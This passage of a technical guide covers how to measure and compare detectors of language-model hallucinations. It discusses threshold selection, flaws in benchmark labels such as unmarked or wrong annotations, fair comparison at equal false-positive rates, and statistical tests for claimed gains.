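In the paper's example of the third cause, the question is which musician recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chooses Eric Clapton, who was associated with them, over Rod Stewart. The record label's name may bias the model toward Clapton. If so, removing the name should make it more likely to choose Stewart.

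Tong and colleagues tested detectors of all these types on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing influential phrases gave an AUROC of 0.95 on trivia questions but only 0.75 on school maths problems. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers, scored 0.79 on the maths problems, and combining the two methods raised this to 0.82. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, the combination would cut the miss rate on maths from about 57% to 49% at a false-positive rate of 10%. It brought no gain on questions about scientists.

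The table is more useful for choosing what to try than for predicting what will work. Tong and colleagues attributed only 11% of the errors on trivia questions to a distracting phrase, yet removing phrases was the best method on those questions. Their full method also needs the word probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, which many commercial services don't provide. All these signals except comparison with a source concern whether the model got the answer wrong, so they may miss a detail that is true but that the source doesn't support.

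### Choosing an operating point

An operating point is a threshold together with the miss rate and false-positive rate it produces. Choosing one directly from labelled answers does not require calibrated probabilities.

1. **Collect labelled answers that the detector has not trained on.** Include enough subtle errors to measure them separately, and set some answers aside for a final check. Reread the confident errors first, because the labels may be wrong. On 26 HaluEval answers that both Jev and GPT-6 Astra seemed to misjudge, a human check found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24.
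2. **Set the price of a miss, or a limit on false alarms.** Also estimate what share of answers in actual use is hallucinated.
3. **Count misses and false alarms at several thresholds.** Convert the counts to rates, then apply the rates to the expected mix of answers.
4. **Pick the cheapest threshold.** If there is a limit on false alarms instead of a price, pick the threshold with the highest recall within it. *HALMES* (2026), a system for models that read images, uses this second method.
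5. **Test combinations against the best single detector at the same false-positive rate.** If a combination doesn't miss fewer errors there, lowering one detector's threshold is simpler.
6. **Fix the threshold and measure both rates on the answers set aside.**

In this invented example, a company has labelled 100 hallucinated answers and 300 without hallucinations, and expects 5% of its chatbot's answers to be hallucinated. The last three columns of the table cover 1,000 answers from the chatbot in use, with the harm from errors expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

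| Threshold | Missed (of 100) | Wrongly flagged (of 300) | Misses, false alarms in use | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 12 | 16, 38 | 358 | 198 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 18 | 12, 57 | 297 | 177 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 48 | 7, 152 | 292 | 222 |
| 0.03 | 12 | 108 | 6, 342 | 462 | 402 |

If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, 0.10 is the best of these thresholds, although the rule for calibrated probabilities would give 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches only two of the 14 errors still missed at 0.10 and wrongly flags 60 more sound answers, which suggests that the detector was confident in most of those misses. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, or the company limits false alarms to 10% of sound answers, 0.30 is the best choice.

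The costs of 297 and 292 are too close to separate, since catching one more hallucinated answer in the sample would change the cost by 10. With so few labels, it is safer to plan for a pessimistic estimate than for the measured one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this on a cascade allowed to lose at most two points of accuracy. Choosing the threshold from the measured loss on about 100 labelled items broke that limit in 40–50% of repeated trials. Requiring the pessimistic end of the estimate to stay within the limit reduced this to about 5%.

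Scores that aren't probabilities can go through the same steps. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a detector whose score only ranks answers. At a threshold of zero, it flags 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones. Its precision in that test was 85%, but would be about 9% if only 5% of answers were wrong.

The company should also repeat the calculation whenever the mix of answers changes. If a new chatbot model cut the share of hallucinated answers from 5% to 1%, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, 0.50 would become the best threshold in the table, even if a miss still counted as much as 20 false alarms.

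## Testing whether fewer errors are missed

A claim that a new method misses fewer errors is only as reliable as the test set used to support it. Some test sets contain natural errors, which models made during an ordinary task and annotators then had to find. Others contain planted errors, which someone deliberately inserted. Planted errors are good for testing one ability, such as noticing a changed number. Natural errors give a better estimate of how many errors a detector will miss in use, provided the annotators found them all.

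### Six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Errors | Where the labels come from | Main weakness for counting misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth* | Natural, from six models of 2023 | Human annotators | Many errors have no mark |
| LLM-AggreFact | Mostly natural, from eleven older datasets | Human annotators with differing rules | Some sound claims count as errors |
| *HaluEval* | Planted by ChatGPT | How each answer was made | Detectors can recognise many wrong answers without the source |
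| *MedHallu* | Planted in medical answers by a language model | How each answer was made | Few near-match errors |
| *FaithBench* | Natural, in summaries by ten models | Human annotators, many of them specialists | Only articles on which detectors disagreed |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural, from three models | 18 trained annotators, by majority vote | Annotators often disagreed, and near-match errors may be scarce |

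TRIVIA+ is the newest of the six. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built it at Amazon and used it in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) to show how much planted errors inflate a detector's scores. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, separately for three benchmarks. It caught 99% of the hallucinated answers in *HaluEval*, 70% in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* and 77% in TRIVIA+. Its false-positive rates, calculated from the published precision and accuracy, were about 0.1%, 9% and 30% respectively.

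In a test on 200 *MedHallu* samples, the detector in *CareGuardAI* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.77 and an F1 of 78.5%. It caught invented mechanisms well but was weaker on wrong statements that fit their context. If half of the samples were hallucinated, flagging every sample would have given an F1 of 67%.

A low score on a benchmark can also come from an older model. The best F1 on TRIVIA+, 0.69, came from a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so it doesn't show that TRIVIA+ is hard for current models. In Liu and colleagues' test on *RAGTruth*, the much newer GPT-6 Sol missed few hallucinated answers, though it raised many false alarms.

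### Texts chosen because detectors disagreed

Tamber and colleagues summarize the original *FaithBench* results as accuracy near 50%, close to chance, even for the best detectors. Scores were this low partly because the developers ran five detectors on summaries of many articles and kept the articles that caused the most disagreement. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it is either 60% or 40%, depending on which side is right.

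This kind of selection could be unfair mainly to the detectors used for it, but Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that the articles are hard for other models too. The table gives balanced accuracy with the same prompt.

| Judge | Helped to select *FaithBench*'s articles | *RAGTruth* summaries | *FaithBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | No | 83.2% | 63.3% |
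| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 81.3% | 58.8% |

All three judges' scores fell by 20 to 23 points. o3-mini reached 84.0% with FaithJudge's marked examples. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. *FaithBench* is useful for comparing detectors on difficult summaries, but its miss rates are a poor guide to miss rates on ordinary summaries.

### Errors that nobody marked

DeFacto, the dataset behind FINAL, was created to study how human feedback helps to revise a summary. A partial list of errors is enough for that, but not for measuring recall. In a second pass with GPT-4o, Peisakhovsky and colleagues raised the number of marked errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent.

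The added errors are probably harder to find than the original ones, since the first annotators missed them. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the original errors and 30% of the 504 added ones, and also reports 300 errors that don't exist.

| | Original labels | Labels after the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | 1,627 | 2,131 |
| Marked errors found | 1,139 | 1,290 |
| Recall | 70% | 60.5% |
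| Reports counted as wrong | 451 | 300 |
| Precision | 72% | 81% |

With the original labels, the detector seems to miss 30% of the errors, but it actually misses almost 40%. The 151 unmarked errors it found also count as false alarms. Incomplete labels therefore favour a detector that flags only what the annotators noticed.

The effect on whole summaries can be larger. Of the 500 summaries first labeled "consistent", 284 kept that label after the second pass, 128 had newly found errors, and the researchers removed the other 88 as too ambiguous. A detector that flagged 28 of the 284 and 77 of the 128 would have a false-positive rate of 25% by the old labels and 10% by the new ones.

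*RAGTruth* has the same problem. Yu and colleagues report that a re-annotation of 408 answers, *RAGTruth++*, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Two of them then relabelled the 2,675 answers of the evaluation set and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as before. They also tested their own detector on these labels, so an independent check would be useful.

If that figure refers to answers, about 1,580 of the 2,675 are hallucinated, rather than 943. Liu and colleagues used the original labels for a set of the same size, so we can work out how much their miss rates could change. The last column assumes that the old marks were all correct and that as many of each judge's false alarms as possible were really unmarked errors, which is the best case for the judge.

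| Judge | Miss rate, original labels | False-positive rate, original labels | Lowest possible miss rate, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 56% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 12.5% |

The three judges had almost the same balanced accuracy on the original labels. On the new, complete labels, GPT-6 Sol could be far ahead, because the Decider flagged too few answers labeled "sound" to have caught many of the unmarked errors. But GPT-6 Sol's extra flags could also be mostly wrong. Only testing the judges against the new labels would show which is true.

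A second pass with a language model can also miss errors, because it adds only those the model can find. GPT-4o often overlooks details that are true but unsupported, so some of these may still be unmarked in FINAL. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that unmarked errors may remain. A tester can estimate how many by having people read a random sample of the texts in which no model found an error. If they read 100 and find no errors, the share of faulty texts in that group is probably below 3%.

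### Labels that are wrong or answer another question

Annotators can also mark correct text as an error, and a detector that rightly passes it is then wrongly counted as missing an error. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each statement. If a model disagreed with the label, its reasoning had to pass three further checks by language models before people reviewed the case. People reviewed 344 such cases and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all statements) and 159 ambiguous statements (9.1%).

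Most of the wrong labels marked supported statements as unsupported. Among the CNN news summaries, the number of statements labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the researchers corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases. A detector that passed the other 26 would have seemed to miss 55% of the errors in those summaries. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) had already found that at least 6% of the labels in the older AggreFact benchmark were wrong, though it checked only cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the label.

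The corrections changed the ranking of nine detectors. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. This doesn't prove that MiniCheck is the worse detector, because language models determined which labels people reviewed. A wrong label that all four models agreed with stayed in the data, and such labels probably favour models that make similar judgements. Still, a lead of one or two points on the uncorrected data is clearly weak evidence that one detector is better than another. The method also saves time. At about four minutes per statement, checking the 344 statements once takes roughly 23 hours, compared with 117 hours for all 1,749.

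Some labels are wrong because they measure something other than truth. Many tests of factual question answering compare a model's answer with a short reference answer and count it as hallucinated if the two share too few words. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, checked such labels against human judgments of 900 answers. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong" and the answer is "Neil Armstrong, in July 1969", a rule that requires the reference to support everything will count the true date as a hallucination. When labels based on this rule were wrong, it was mostly because they counted true content as hallucinated. For most combinations of judge and answering model, telling the judge to assess truth instead brought its labels closer to the human ones.

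The strict rule is the right one for text that should stick to its source, and Niu and colleagues applied it to *RAGTruth*. The labels and the detector's instructions have to follow the same rule. Otherwise, rewriting the prompt may reduce "misses" just by making the detector's definition match the annotators'.

### TRIVIA+ and noisy labels

Chen and colleagues list seven requirements for a benchmark:

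1. The errors are natural.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The source texts are long.
4. The training labels contain realistic mistakes, as a company's own labels would.
5. The errors include both contradictions and unsupported additions.
6. Several models wrote the answers.
7. The texts come from several domains.

They regard the first two as essential. None of the 23 older benchmarks they compared meets all seven, and the two largest gaps are long sources and realistic training labels. The list doesn't require contrasting pairs or labels for how subtle an error is. These would help more with near-match errors than a wider range of domains would.

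TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated, and its sources are up to 94,000 characters long. Up to six annotators voted on the label for each sentence, using a strict standard for what counts as supported. In one example from the guidelines, an answer gives the full name and job title of Pixar's Pete Docter, but the sentence counts as unsupported because the article only calls him "Docter".

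Even trained annotators found this difficult. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If a benchmark used labels from one such annotator, a perfect detector would score only about 77%.

Chen and colleagues looked for likely hallucinations by starting with questions on which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. An answer with one wrong digit usually shares most of its words with the reference, so this step may have removed many near-match errors. They found that detectors' AUROC varied by at most 0.05 with the amount of overlap. This suggests that the selection had little effect on overall difficulty, but it doesn't show that subtle errors are common enough to measure.

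Chen and colleagues then tested the effect of worse labels. A judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels written by a language-model judge, which were only 75% accurate, because the two judges made the same mistakes and those mistakes counted as correct. Its F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61 when 15% of the human labels were flipped at random.

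Wrong labels distort recall most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and 2% of the labels are wrong among both hallucinated and sound answers. Then one hallucinated answer is labelled "sound" and 19 sound answers are labelled "hallucinated". A perfect detector would seem to miss 19 of the 68 answers labelled "hallucinated", or 28%, because those 19 are sound. Rereading the 68 answers takes little time and removes most of the distortion.

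Noise in training labels did less damage. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, and results for judges with examples in their prompts changed very little. According to the paper's introduction, realistic noise causes the damage rather than random flips, but random flips lowered F1 just as much. Only accuracy supports the claim, since it fell only with realistic noise.

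### Compare at the same false-positive rate

Once the labels are sound, the most important step is to set both detectors to the same false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues' results on the *RAGTruth* questions show why. The false-positive rates and d′ are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 86% | 21% | 1.89 |
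| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 70% | 9% | 1.88 |

The judge missed less than half as many hallucinations as the fine-tuned model, but its d′ was nearly the same. The fine-tuned model gives a score, so a direct test would be to lower its threshold until it flags 21% of the sound answers, as the judge does, and then count its misses again.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tests judges on errors planted in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors and o4-mini 92.0%, but DeepSeek also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered reasoning. A similar correction, subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate, puts o4-mini first.

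If neither detector gives a score, the tester can't match the rates exactly. The best option is then to report both rates and d′ for each detector. The further apart the false-positive rates are, the less confident the tester can be in the comparison.

### Tune on separate data

A threshold or prompt chosen on the test set will fit that set's peculiarities and look better than it is. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds of their score-based detectors on the test answers because the share of hallucinated answers differed between their validation and test data. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 29.6% of all answers to *RAGTruth*'s questions are hallucinated, but the share works out to about 18% in the part Chen and colleagues used for testing.

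A threshold that maximises F1 depends on this share, but one that gives a chosen false-positive rate depends only on the scores of sound answers. The tester can therefore set the false-positive threshold on validation data, without using the test set.

When there is too little data for a separate set, cross-fitting is a reasonable substitute. Liu and colleagues split the items into five parts, chose the settings for their cascades on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. Answers based on the same document should stay in the same part.

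### Break recall down by kind of error

An average detection rate can hide a lower rate for some kinds of error. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested a detector that tries to catch a wrong answer while the model is still generating it. With false positives limited to 30%, the detector caught 66% of the hallucinations on one set of trivia questions. It caught 92% of the kind the paper calls "flickering" but only 58% of the kind it calls "ghost".

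Near-match errors can be usefully grouped by the kinds of miss from FINAL, such as true additions and wrong combinations, and by grades of difficulty, such as Verma's unrelated cases, related cases and wrong pages. The threshold should be the same for every group, because using a separate one for each would require knowing the kind of error before finding it.

### Score contrasting pairs on both sides

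With contrasting pairs, the tester can score as *DELULU* does, counting a pair as right only if the detector gives the right verdict on both versions. A detector that flags 90% of texts at random has a recall of 90%, but it gets only 9% of pairs right (0.9 × 0.1).

A high threshold can also lower the pair score, because the detector then passes both versions. If the detector gives each version a score, the tester should separately count how often the wrong version scores higher, since this count doesn't depend on the threshold. A detector that does well on this count but badly on the pair score may only need a different threshold.

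The right and wrong answers in *MedHallu* and *HaluEval* can be scored the same way, but they often differ in more than one detail, so a good result on them is weaker evidence than a good result on pairs that differ in a single word.

### Take the source away

If the errors can be recognised only by checking the source, a detector that can't see the source should perform close to chance. LLM-AggreFact nearly met this standard in Kumar and colleagues' tests, but the DeBERTa detector scored far above chance on *HaluEval*'s questions without seeing the source.

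Shortcuts like these can account for most of a reported result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six widely used datasets were built in ways that raised detectors' AUROC by up to 0.43, enough to make a detector little better than chance look excellent. Kumar and colleagues' wrong-source test is a useful second check.

### Allow for chance

With 100 hallucinated texts and a measured recall of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that on each side, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. At the same recall, the margin on each side falls to about 5 points with 400 hallucinated texts and 3 points with 1,000. Adding texts without hallucinations doesn't reduce the margin, because recall is calculated only from the hallucinated ones.

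Testing both detectors on the same texts reveals smaller differences between them. McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues used to compare prompts, ignores the texts on which two detectors agree. If the old detector catches 60 of 100 errors and the new one catches 70, the test uses only the errors that one detector caught and the other missed.

| Errors only the new detector catches | Errors only the old one catches | Chance of a gap this large if they are equally good |
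|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

Both gains are 10 points, but only the first is convincing. The tester should also run the same test on the texts without hallucinations to see whether false alarms changed.

The paired bootstrap serves a similar purpose for measures such as balanced accuracy. It draws samples of texts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the detectors for each sample. Liu and colleagues did this 2,000 times. The Decider led Jev by 0.1 points on *RAGTruth*, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.6, so either detector could be better. If several texts share a source, as *FaithBench*'s ten summaries per article do, the tester should draw each source with all its texts, because errors on the same source tend to be correlated.

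Trying many prompts also raises the risk that one will appear to help by chance. If 20 prompts make no difference and each is tested at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 64%. Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple tests when they compared the other judges with Jev.

Lin and colleagues tested models on 1,161 real peer reviews, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. A fine-tuned Qwen3 32B caught all 20 and flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and flagged 0.3%. The 15-point difference in recall comes from only three reviews, and two equally good detectors would differ by this much about a quarter of the time. The difference in false alarms, about 252 compared with 3, is far too large to be chance. Someone who must find every error could still prefer the fine-tuned model, since it cuts the reading from 1,161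 reviews to 272, but 20 errors are too few to show that it misses fewer than Claude Opus 4.7 does.

### Checklist for a paper that reports fewer misses

Few papers meet every item on this list. The false-positive rate is the one essential figure, because lowering the threshold for flagging errors also reduces misses.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What counts as an error? | The labels and the detector's instructions use the same rule, either truth or support |
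| Which class is "positive"? | Hallucinated text. If it is sound text, the paper's "false negatives" are false alarms |
| Are the errors natural or planted? | Separate results for each |
| Did anyone look for unmarked errors? | A second round of labelling, or a hand check of texts that all detectors passed |
| Did a language model write the labels? | A human check, especially if a similar model is the detector |
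| How many sound texts does the method flag? | A false-positive rate, or enough figures to calculate one from F1 and precision |
| Is the comparison fair? | The old detector has the same source text, a good prompt and the same false-positive rate |
| Where did the prompt and threshold come from? | Data that the final test doesn't include |
| Which errors does it still miss? | Recall for near-match errors and for details that are true but unsupported |
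| Does it need the source? | Results close to chance when the source is missing |
| How many hallucinated texts were in the test? | An interval for recall and a paired test, with a correction if there were many comparisons |
| How old are the models? | Current detectors as the baseline, since a gain over a model from 2024 may have disappeared |
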